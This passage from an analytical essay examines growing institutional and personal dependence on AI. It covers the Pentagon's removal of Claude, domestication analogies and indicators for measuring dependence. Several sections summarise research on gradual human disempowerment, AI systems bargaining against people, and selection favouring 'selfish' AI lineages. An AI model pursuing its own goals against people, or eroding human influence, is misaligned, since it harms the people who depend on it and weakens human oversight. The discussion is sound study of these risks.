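The Defense Department argues that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. One official told Axios that it would be unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him worry that the company might one day disable its software.

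Anthropic says that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. The company's limits were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department remove Claude if it preferred another supplier.

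Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it said the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, according to the majority, the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

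On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while GSA lists Claude for all federal agencies.

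Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" to disable Claude. The appeals court's majority replied that the department could not use AI "trapped in amber". It would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. A customer of any AI supplier can therefore have a working copy of a model and still depend on the company that makes the next one.

The department now has the same relationship with OpenAI, Google and xAI, although it can switch to another if one lets it down. It also uses *open-weight* models, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. The supplier cannot take these back, but open-weight models too will fall behind unless somebody keeps training new ones.

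### Dependence on one supplier and dependence on AI

When the department replaced Claude with several other models, it became less dependent on any one supplier, like a software firm with a second coding agent ready. It was no less dependent on AI, because the change did not restore ways of working without it and the department was encouraging staff to use more of it at the time.

One defence official told Vincent they had ordered their team to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, to make people learn. Another official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of AI agents and of a connection to the office inbox, rather than the replacement models. If the department supplies these features, its staff will have more reason to rely on AI, whichever company makes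 it.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, that is 4,000 hours of work reduced to four. He sells the software, so the figures may be generous. If they are right, and the military moves the other 49 planners to different jobs, the remaining planner can switch to another AI model when one fails. But if all the models fail, the military needs 49 more people who still know how to plan by hand.

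Having several suppliers could even speed up this kind of change. A manager who worries that one company might withdraw its product has a reason to keep the old way of working. Once three other companies offer a similar product, the manager has less to worry about and can more easily justify closing the old office. I have no evidence that this has happened at the Pentagon, where the switch is only a few months old.

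Losing every AI supplier at once is much less likely than losing one, and an agency could reasonably accept that risk for letters, summaries and routine analysis. Like an airline, it might still want to keep staff in practice at doing the few urgent tasks without AI. To decide which tasks need this, it has to consider its dependence on AI as a whole, and a contract with a second supplier does not require it to do so.

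### When the supplier has a plan

A company that gives away software has a commercial reason to think about what its customers will do when the free period ends. If the former salespeople are right, Microsoft thought about this in detail. By contrast, neither the wolves nor the people who fed them could have planned the domestication of dogs, and the US government did not open GPS to civilians in order to charge them for it later.

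There is no comparable evidence about the AI companies. An outside analyst, quoted in Briefly's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing*, presumes that they expect to embed their services in agencies and eventually charge more. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence of what the companies planned. They could also have wanted to win customers from each other or to please the administration. Anthropic kept two restrictions at the risk of losing its largest known military agreement, and offered to help the customer leave.

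The objection to Microsoft's offer is that agencies may have stayed because leaving would have taken work, whether or not they would have chosen the product again. It is not improper for a company to hope that customers will like a product too much to give it up.

In the case of Microsoft's free year, the buyers still seem to have drifted into dependence. A White House official told ProPublica that the individual agencies alone had decided whether to accept the offer. Each could reasonably want better security at no immediate cost. The official also said the White House was concerned about relying too much on any single technology supplier, but by then the agencies had installed the software and many were paying for it.

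## What the cases share, and how far domestication resembles reliance on AI

In each case, people or animals took up something because it helped them immediately, and it later became hard to give up. The cases differ more in who could have stopped the process and in how anyone found out how far it had gone.

| Case | What attracted users | What decayed | Who could have decided | What revealed the dependence | Reversed? |
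|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Food near people, or care as adopted pups | Ability to live in the wild | Nobody who could foresee dogs | Unclear, since stray dogs still eat human refuse | Dingoes live wild |
| Trains at Ithaca | Faster trips by car and air | Passenger trains | The railroad and its regulator | Nobody measured it | No |
| Satellite timing | Free, exact time | Loran-C and practice with backups | Governments, and each firm for its own equipment | Official studies, then the 2016 error | No, but some countries are building backups |
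| Cash in Sweden | Quick payment by card and app | Places to withdraw, spend and deposit cash | Parliament | The Riksbank's surveys | Partly, by law |
| Airline flying | Less work and safer flights | Navigation by radio beacon, probably | Regulators and airlines | Simulator tests | Partly, through compulsory practice |
| Colonoscopy | Help in spotting growths | Attention without the software, possibly | Clinics | A trial that switched the software on and off | Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss |
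| Software work | Faster, easier coding | Debugging practice and knowledge of the code | Managers | Programmers who refused to work without AI | No |
| Microsoft's security software | A free year | Rival products | Each agency | Paid renewals | No |
| Claude in military systems | Capable AI with a security clearance | Planning by hand, possibly | The Defense Department | An order to remove it | The supplier changed, but reliance on AI continued |

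Most of these cases follow the same sequence. Someone adopts a tool for one task while the old way still works. Other people start using it, or the same people use it for more tasks. The old way then loses users or funding, or people get out of practice at it, often without anyone deciding to end it. Giving up the tool gets harder, but nobody notices until there is a failure, a survey or a bill. By the time a body with authority decides what to do, its options are worse than they were at the start.

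Several cases depart from this sequence. In colonoscopy, doctors' old skill may never have decayed, or may have returned once they stopped using the software. In Sweden, the Riksbank measured the decline of cash before any serious failure, and parliament acted while nearly all food shops still accepted cash. The Defense Department could drop Claude within about seven months because rival companies had models ready. Some software firms ordered their staff to use AI, so at least the first step there was deliberate.

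The cases also can't show how often reliance turns into dependence, because researchers and reporters tend to study a technology after somebody suspects trouble. Nobody has counted the tools that offices used every day for years and then dropped quickly and easily.

### People as the wolves

The commensal pathway could apply to AI in two ways. In one, people are in the position of the wolves, and cheap help from AI takes the place of the scraps around the camp. People try it, get used to it and come to rely on it for part of their living. Eventually the supplier gains a say in how they work, much as people gained control over how dogs bred.

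If this comparison is right, the people most at ease with AI should change first, as the calmest wolves would have done. Offices might also divide into heavy users and abstainers if people mostly hire and work with others who share their habits. In the simulation by Elzinga and colleagues, the wolves split into two groups only when they preferred mates like themselves. If heavy users and abstainers mixed freely, most offices would end up in between. Nobody has tested either prediction.

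The comparison does not hold for what the provider gets in return. Hunters lost little or nothing when wolves ate their scraps, and at first they got nothing back. AI companies sell their help, so the relationship usually begins as a trade. Even when the help is free, the company may be hoping for a later sale, as former salespeople said of Microsoft's free year. Such an offer is closer to Zeder's directed pathway, which starts with a plan.

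Offices also change by a different process from wolves, which changed through inheritance over many generations. An office changes because its staff form new habits, its manager doesn't replace someone who retires, or a director signs a three-year contract. This can happen within a few years, as it did in software work.

The same difference makes it easier for an office to undo its dependence than for dogs to regain what their ancestors lost. An office can hire someone who remembers the old method, as long as such people are still available.

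### People as the farmers

In the other comparison, AI is the newcomer and people are its hosts. AI models learn from writing, pictures and code that people produced for other reasons. AI was perhaps closest to being a commensal in the early years, when companies trained models on public text but few people used them, though some writers would say that the unpaid use of their work harmed them. People later found the models useful and began to rearrange their work around them.

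Crops are a closer parallel here than dogs. In the 1980s the archaeologist David Rindos argued that farming began as unintended *coevolution*, in which two species each change in response to the other. People who gathered wild grain brought home more from plants whose seeds stayed on the stalk, and they spilled some of it near their camps. Over many generations the plants and the people came to depend on each other, the plants for sowing and the people for food.

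Farmers could become dependent on crops without forgetting how to gather wild food. Suppose a valley can feed 100 people by gathering and 1,000 by farming. After some generations of farming, 1,000 people live there. Even if all of them know every edible wild plant, gathering can feed only 100 of them.

If the comparison with domestication holds, an institution can become dependent on AI by taking on more work than people could do, even if every member keeps their skills. Anthropic already shows signs of this, since its AI agents make far more decisions than its staff could check.

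Early farmers could have made each choice knowingly and still have drifted into dependence, like the landowners and officials who drained the marshes in Odum's account. A woman who sows a patch of grain chooses next year's harvest without choosing the long-term result, a valley with ten times as many people, none of whom can safely abandon their fields. Critics of Rindos object that early farmers knew what they were doing, because people who live by gathering know plants well and can see that seeds grow where they fall. This is a good objection to the idea that farming began without any human intention, but it doesn't rule out unintended dependence.

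The comparison with crops fails because companies design AI to attract customers and can raise its price or withdraw it. No company designed or controlled wild wheat. Farmers could also keep seed and sow it the next year, whereas most AI customers use a model that stays on the supplier's machines. Open-weight models are more like seed, since a customer can keep a copy.

The comparison with wolves fits a person who gradually stops practising a skill, and the comparison with farmers fits an organisation that expands until it cannot go back. These comparisons suggest what to look for, but evidence that either will happen with AI has to come from people and institutions that use it.

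### When careful users fall behind

Neither comparison explains why someone who sees the danger of relying on AI might do so anyway. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers an explanation based on how much people check AI's work. Users who mainly want to produce a lot tend to accept AI's answers, because they are fluent and often right, and checking takes time. Users who would rather check may then have to stop to keep up with them.

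Hila models this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by making one choice, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it. Hila only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers here are invented. Two colleagues who both check their AI's work get 3 points each, and two who both accept it unchecked get 2 each. If only one checks, that colleague gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each colleague gains 1 point by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop checking and get 2 instead of 3.

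An employer could change this by penalising unchecked work. With a penalty of 1.5, a worker who skips checking gets 2.5 if the colleague checks and 0.5 if the colleague doesn't. A worker who checks gets 3 or 1 respectively, so checking is the better choice whatever the colleague does. Hila likewise argues that institutional rules could prevent the worst result.

The model depends entirely on the assumed order of the payoffs, and Hila has no data showing that real offices fit it. A self-employed translator who loses a client after an unchecked mistake bears much of the loss herself, so she may have no dilemma. The model is more plausible where mistakes harm other people or are discovered long after the worker has collected the reward.

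### When institutions need people less

As people delegate more to AI, the institutions they work for may also need them less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could erode human influence without any AI system seizing power. In their account, people influence economies, governments and cultures both deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep their support.

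The erosion would begin with competition. A firm that lets AI make decisions may outperform one that insists on human oversight, so other firms do the same. People and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, sometimes before it can do the work. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

A remedy for one part of this process could make another part worse. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think such effects could combine until people cannot regain their influence, even if each AI system does what its owner asked.

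As partial evidence, they point to states that live on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the need for taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. There is also no modern example of the full process. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century.

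The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work, and on institutions serving people largely because the institutions need them. Neither is certain, but the argument raises a possibility that a study of users' habits would miss, which is that an employer may need a worker less even as she becomes more dependent on AI.

### How much AI must need people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a similar concern as bargaining between people and a population of AI systems that act as if they have goals. Mohseni mainly asks whether both can be better off than they would be without each other if the AI does not care about people at all.

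The two parties divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and the AI gets 1 − x. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep without human help. With that help, it produces an amount proportional to 1 − x. Alone, it has all the resources but produces only θ. It therefore gains from cooperating only if

1 − x > θ

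which means that people's share must be less than 1 − θ. People also need a minimum share, h. This must be large enough to make them as well off as they were before AI, and to sustain the labour and institutions that the AI needs. A deal that benefits both sides is possible only if

θ < 1 − h

Mohseni's numerical case sets people's wellbeing at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people hold everything, so x = 1 and s = 1. If AI triples productivity, s = 3, and one third of the resources gives people the same wellbeing, because sx is again 1. Sustaining labour and institutions takes less than that, 5% of resources, so h, the share people need, is one third, and the AI's independence must stay below two thirds. An AI with an independence of 0.5 could give people up to half the resources without ending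 up worse off from the deal. At 0.8 it could give up only a fifth, which is less than people need.

The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this condition, because it multiplies output by the same factor with or without people. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that people benefit, since an AI with enough bargaining power could give them only what it takes to keep their help. Mohseni considers one possible path on which the AI's bargaining power and independence rise together. On that path, unless the AI cares about people, the relationship stops benefiting both sides when independence reaches only about 0.34.

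To keep their influence in the model, people must also control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as its supply of chips. It is not enough for AI to need people in general, because several identical groups offering the same help undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal.

The prediction that mutual benefit will end depends on Mohseni's assumption that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. AI still needs people to build and run chip factories and power stations, and it may go on needing them if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Nobody has measured θ for the real economy. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and everyone else's welfare depends on how much the controllers need or care about them.

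### Whether helpful AI would spread

Even if AI continues to need people, the systems that spread most may not be the ones that help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when natural selection would favour helpful AI. It treats related AI systems as lineages that spread when people deploy them, vary through training and compete for computing power. In the model, a lineage that helps people gives up some immediate growth, and competing lineages may share the benefits of a larger or more capable human population.

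Helpfulness can still be an advantage if systems in a lineage tend to fail together and people restore the helpful ones first. Suppose good and bad years alternate. In a good year, each selfish system becomes 3 and each helpful one becomes 1.2. In a bad year, systems fail together and people restore most of the helpful ones, so 80% of those survive, compared with 10% of the selfish ones.

| Mix in the lineage | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Size after two years |
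|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | × 3 | × 0.1 | 0.30 |
| All helpful | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Three quarters helpful | × 1.65 | × 0.625 | 1.03 |

Only the mixed lineage grows. This is why Lo and Zhao describe helpful behaviour as a hedge against shared failures. But if AI could restore itself so well that 80% of selfish systems also survived a bad year, an all-selfish lineage would grow to 2.4 times its size in two years, and helping people would no longer be an advantage. Helping would also lose its advantage if people could not tell helpful systems from selfish ones and restored both equally.

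People may also stop making the effort to tell AI systems apart, because evaluating them takes work and people who do none of it share the benefits. Even when selection favours some helpful behaviour, it may not favour enough to keep the human population from declining. If AI can't restore itself at all, though, a shrinking human population weakens AI too. In the model, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero.

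These results depend on the assumption that people reward AI for benefiting people in general, but buyers reward what suits them, as the Defense Department did when it dropped Claude over Anthropic's restrictions. Companies also redesign their AI systems on purpose, so a new version doesn't necessarily inherit the old one's behaviour in the way the model behind these results requires.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) is more optimistic about stable coexistence. In its simulations of physical, psychological and social relations between people and AI, both sides do well and neither dominates when governance is suitable. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, to lock-in with weak benefits, or to less freedom to develop. But the equations assume that governance is a stabilising force, so the simulations can't show whether real regulators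 would have that effect.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Some biologists have asked whether people and AI could become so closely linked that they evolve as a single unit. The origin of complex cells is a precedent. Two kinds of microbe combined, and one gave rise to the cell's nucleus while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that outside conditions can start such a process. He describes an experiment in which researchers put equal mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, red and green were still living together. When the researchers chose mixtures at random instead, the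 faster-growing green bacteria took over. Selection had acted on whole mixtures, although the two kinds of bacteria began with no special relationship.

Rainey imagines a society in which every child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children, those combinations would become more common. Selection would then act on the pair, and people and AI could become increasingly dependent on each other.

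Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in a 2025 article. They suggest that humans could become parts of a whole that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes their view that people could supply reproduction and energy while AI coordinates information. It lists people's growing dependence on AI among the early signs of such a change. Hochberg says there that the change would be neither abnormal "nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions took some autonomy from the parts but produced more stable forms of life.

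Dependence would produce a new individual only if the pair also reproduced and its offspring inherited the combination. A family can depend on the electricity grid for generations without the two evolving as one organism. No society has Rainey's inheritance rule, and people can change AI suppliers many times in a lifetime.

Firms may be more realistic candidates than families, because they can copy their methods much faster than people have children. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that a firm could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, then copy that system into a new firm with new staff. If the new firms resembled the old one, competition could favour whichever combinations copied themselves best. Staff might then keep their jobs largely by fitting the AI's routines. Rainey calls the analysis speculative and does not identify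 a firm that reproduces this way.

### The case for dependence

Almost everyone already depends on strangers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which requires farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas. No coffee drinker could easily replace them all. People accept this dependence because specialists produce far more than households could alone. Someone who refused all of it would have to grow food, make clothes and treat illnesses, and would probably do most of it badly. Defenders of AI can argue that it extends the same division of labour, much as compilers did for programmers.

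Mutual dependence can also protect people. An AI company that needs its customers' money has a reason to keep them satisfied. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, argues that people keep their bargaining power as long as they are indispensable. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks there could be well-paid work for most people even if AI became better than them at every task, because the supply of AI would still be limited. The essayist Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

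Growth would also help. If AI made resources ten times as productive instead of three times, people in Mohseni's numerical case would need only a tenth of those resources to be as well off as before. A deal could then benefit both sides until the AI's independence reached 0.9. People could be far less important to the economy than they are now and still live better.

Domestication offers some support for this view. Dogs now vastly outnumber wolves, although many free-roaming dogs die young. But a domestic animal's position can change when people stop needing it. Mohseni points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the horses had become no worse at their work.

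The division of labour is also safer when there are many suppliers who are unlikely to fail together. When one farm has a bad harvest, thousands of others can make up for it. But only a few companies supply the leading AI models, and several services may rely on the same model or data centre. Smith also acknowledges an exception to his argument. If people could turn energy into more computing power, it might pay to use that energy for AI even if people went hungry.

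For everyday institutions, the strongest argument for accepting dependence is that a fallback costs money. Suppose a firm gains $100,000 a year from AI and would lose $500,000 in a long outage, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, which leaves an expected net gain of $90,000. A fallback that costs $30,000 a year and cuts the damage to $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $8,000, so the firm would do better to depend on AI without one.

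With a 10% chance of failure, the same fallback would reduce the expected loss by $40,000 and be worth buying. A firm that has never estimated how likely it is to lose its AI, or how much damage that would do, cannot tell which calculation applies to it.

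## Measurements that could make the drift visible

An *indicator* is a repeated measurement that shows whether reliance is turning into dependence. Sweden's central bank had one for cash because it repeatedly asked people how they had last paid. For AI, organisations most often publish figures on use, but use can stay the same for years while people lose the ability to manage without the tool.

### What usage figures leave out

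The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that the surveys differed in scope and in the firms they covered, so the rise is hard to measure exactly.

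Even identical surveys would show only that more firms use AI, not how much they depend on it. They would count a bank that uses AI to draft emails any clerk could write the same as a bank that uses it to spot fraud in a way nobody on its staff could reproduce by hand.

Employers' records can also miss much of their workers' AI use. Only 28% of workers who use AI at work rely on a platform that their company or team shares, according to a survey by the Acceleration Agency reported in HRD's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss*. If that is typical, a company that counts only log-ins to its official chatbot misses most of its workers who use AI.

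### An office where AI use never changes

In this invented example, an office answers 100 letters on a normal day and uses AI for 80% of them. That share stays the same for three years. Meanwhile, the people who remember how to work without AI retire, the standard letters go out of date, and newer staff never learn to write a reply from scratch. Over the three years, the number of letters the office could answer on a day without AI falls from 90 to 50.

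| What someone could have measured | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters answered with AI | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Output after one day without AI, as a share of normal | 90% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Time needed to get back to 90% without AI | 1 day | 2 weeks | 2 months | 5 months |
| AI suppliers, and the data centres they use | 2 in 2 | 2 in 2 | 2 in 1 | 2 in 1 |
| AI drafts that staff change | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
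| Work lost in real outages that year | None | None | 20 minutes | None |

The measures in the middle four rows all got worse, though one of those changes, the suppliers' move to one data centre, had nothing to do with the staff's skills. A director who saw only the first or last row would think that nothing had happened. The last row would be reassuring because the only outage was so short that staff waited for it to end.

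### What financial regulators propose to count

Finance is one of the few industries with a published list of such measurements. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. That October it published a long list of possible indicators in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The table sorts the most relevant indicators into the five kinds from the office example.

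| Kind of indicator | Examples from the Financial Stability Board's list |
|---|---|
| Performance without AI | None |
| Time and cost to leave | Estimated cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers; their relative price and performance |
| Concentration | Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers; number of critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones |
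| Checking | How far AI systems make decisions automatically; inspectors' findings about how firms manage their models |
| Outages | Firms' reports of incidents affecting their AI suppliers |

The board acknowledged that regulators know little of this. Fewer than half of those that responded collect monitoring data every year, and none does so more often. They lack a common definition of AI. Some banks class a model they have bought and modified as the supplier's, while others class it as their own. Many surveys are voluntary, so the firms that answer may not be typical. Many AI suppliers are outside financial regulators' reach. The board found little evidence that regulators had examined in depth whether firms could replace one AI service with another.

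### Performance without the tool

The most direct measure is how much people can do, and how well, with AI switched off. An employer can measure this by turning AI off for a day or for a random sample of tasks. A regulator could require such tests, as aviation regulators require time in a simulator. The Polish colonoscopy study relied on days when the software was off.

People may refuse to take part, as METR found when programmers turned down its study, and those who refuse may be the most dependent. The test also disrupts more work as dependence grows. On a day without AI, the invented office completes 10 fewer letters at the start and 50 fewer after three years. Testing a fifth of the staff at a time would reduce those losses to 2 and 10, but the staff being tested could ask colleagues who still had AI for help, which would make the office look better prepared than it was.

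This indicator can fall even when nobody has lost a skill. Suppose the staff could still answer 90 letters a day without AI after three years, but AI had raised a normal day's output from 100 letters to 180. The unaided share would again fall from 90% to 50%. The office would be dependent in both cases if people had come to expect 180 replies a day, but training would help only in the first. In the second, the office would need more staff or a list of letters that could wait. An office should therefore record the number of letters as well as the percentage.

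Asking people how they would manage without AI is much cheaper than testing them. The software company GoTo surveyed 2,500 employees and IT leaders, and 30% of employees felt they couldn't function without AI, according to ITPro's *Are AI tools making us less intelligent?* In Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* (2026), a survey of 2,900 full-time UK workers, 42% worried about depending on AI tools. Henley also ran a survey in 2025, so it could track these worries from year to year.

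Another 2026 survey measured *cognitive dependency*, the researcher's label for a group of habits that include deferring to AI's answers, feeling confident after a brief review and finding it hard to do tasks alone. It covered 299 employees of UK organisations that had formally introduced AI, in six sectors including health care, education and finance. Daily users reported these habits most strongly. But respondents answered only once, and their work was not tested. They also decided what counted as a brief review, and a brief review may be enough for a routine email. The link with daily use doesn't show that AI caused the difficulty, because people who find a task hard may use AI more.

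All these surveys record how people feel about their own ability, which they can misjudge badly. The programmers in METR's first study, for example, misjudged their speed with AI.

### Time and cost to go back or switch

This indicator estimates how much money and how many days an employer would need to stop using its current AI system. The employer needs two estimates, one for moving to another supplier and one for working without AI. In the invented office, switching suppliers might take a week throughout the three years, while the time needed to restore the old way of working grows from a day to five months. A manager who tracked only the time needed to switch suppliers would miss the growing dependence.

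A firm's finance department can gather estimates for most of the costs of switching models, such as new licences, retraining and lost output. Regulators could ask firms for the same estimates, as the Financial Stability Board suggests. As a quicker check, the Board suggests comparing the price and performance of competing models in public rankings. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an alternative exists, but two models with equal scores may not be equally easy to adopt if a firm has spent years adjusting its instructions, files and procedures to suit one of them.

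A firm's estimate of how long it would take to stop using an AI system is a guess until someone tries. The Pentagon overran its own deadline for removing Claude. The people making the estimate may not know everywhere the firm uses AI, and they tend to forget unrecorded uses. A firm can improve its estimate by moving one small task to another supplier, or back to manual work, and comparing the actual time with the forecast. If that task takes three times as long as expected, the rest of the plan probably needs more time too.

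### Suppliers and the parts they share

Concentration is easier to measure. Each firm can list its AI suppliers and the cloud companies, models and data centres those suppliers rely on, but only a regulator or industry body can combine the lists to see how many firms depend on the same one.

In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms called highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%, according to DIGIT. Reliance on outside suppliers seems to have grown faster for highly material systems, although the change in respondents makes this uncertain. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported.

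The 79% figure counts relationships, so a small experiment may count as much as a bank's main fraud system. It also doesn't show whether a firm could move to a fourth provider. Firms may also know little about what they have bought. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that only 24% said they understood their outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety.

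A list of suppliers may not show that they share a dependency. Suppose an office has two AI suppliers, and each is down on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If every failure comes from a data centre they share, both will be down together on three or four days a year. The invented office had two suppliers throughout, so counting them would not have revealed the change in the second year.

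### How carefully people check

People who check AI's work and sometimes overrule it are at least practising part of the task. An employer can measure how often staff change or reject AI drafts, how long they spend checking each one, and how many mistakes they miss. The AI supplier can also collect some of this data if staff edit drafts inside its product.

A Microsoft researcher told Fortune (2025) that, in a survey-based study, people who saw a task as low-stakes might review AI's output less critically. Reviewing one unimportant letter less critically is sensible, but someone who treats every letter as unimportant gets no practice at checking. Allwork.Space's *AI Reliance Undermines Confidence At Work, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that Middlesex University researchers surveyed 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States, and that those who challenged AI's output kept more confidence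 in their own reasoning. Confident people may also be more willing to challenge it in the first place, which could explain the result.

The share of drafts that staff change is hard to interpret because it depends on both the AI and the checker. In the invented office, it falls from 16% to 4%. Suppose that at the start 20% of drafts contain a mistake and staff catch four in five of them, which gives 16%. The fall to 4% would be good news if the AI had improved until only 5% of drafts contained a mistake and staff were as careful as before. But the share would also fall to 4% if the AI stayed the same and staff caught only one mistake in five, and the office would then be sending out 16 faulty letters in every 100 drafts, up from 4.

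An employer can test whether staff still check AI drafts by planting known mistakes. If a supervisor slips 50 faulty drafts into a month's work and staff catch 40, they are still checking carefully. The supervisor must remove the faulty drafts that staff miss before they go out, and staff may resent the trick or learn to recognise the planted drafts.

### Signs of surrendered judgement in 1.5 million conversations

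In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for people handing over personal judgement to AI. They used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

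They also rated four conditions that may increase this risk, including "reliance and dependency". At the moderate level, a person struggles to function without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable. At the severe level, the person cannot get through the day without it. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Sign in the conversation | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
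| AI could distort the person's beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Person hands over value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Person hands over value-laden decisions or actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its words unchanged. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

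The study is much less informative about dependence at work. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge it or act on her values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A programmer who can no longer debug would usually not count either. A screening step also removed purely technical conversations. In addition, someone who can't write a report without Claude has little reason to say so when asking for one.

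The rates are per conversation, not per person, and one very dependent person might have hundreds of conversations a week while another might mention the problem once a year. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can still confuse moderate with severe. When something is as rare as 1 in 2,500, a few wrong ratings can change the figure considerably.

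Anthropic also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, but the company can't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were giving feedback. Users rated conversations with this potential higher than average. Ratings were below average when people appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but not when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A supplier that tracked only customer satisfaction could therefore mistake growing dependence for success.

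Only a supplier can run a study like this on its own users' conversations, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic published unflattering figures about itself, but the study does not oblige competitors to do the same.

### What happens in real outages

An outage tests everyone who uses the service at once, including people who would have refused to join a study. Employers can record how much work stopped, what staff did instead, and how long they took to catch up. Suppliers can record when the service failed, and regulators can collect both sets of records.

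The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and several features of share trading, including volume and how much prices varied. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to trade. It is weaker evidence that they depended on it, because an investor who waits an hour for ChatGPT to return may lose nothing that matters.

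Most outages are too short to show much about dependence. Staff can postpone work for 20 minutes whether or not they remember how to do it by hand, so we learn little from a short outage about how they would cope with a longer one. The outages in the Royal Academy of Engineering's list last from 10 minutes to a month. An office that has had no serious outage may be well prepared or just lucky. Regulators often collect reports of technical failures in general, so they can't easily pick out those that involve AI.

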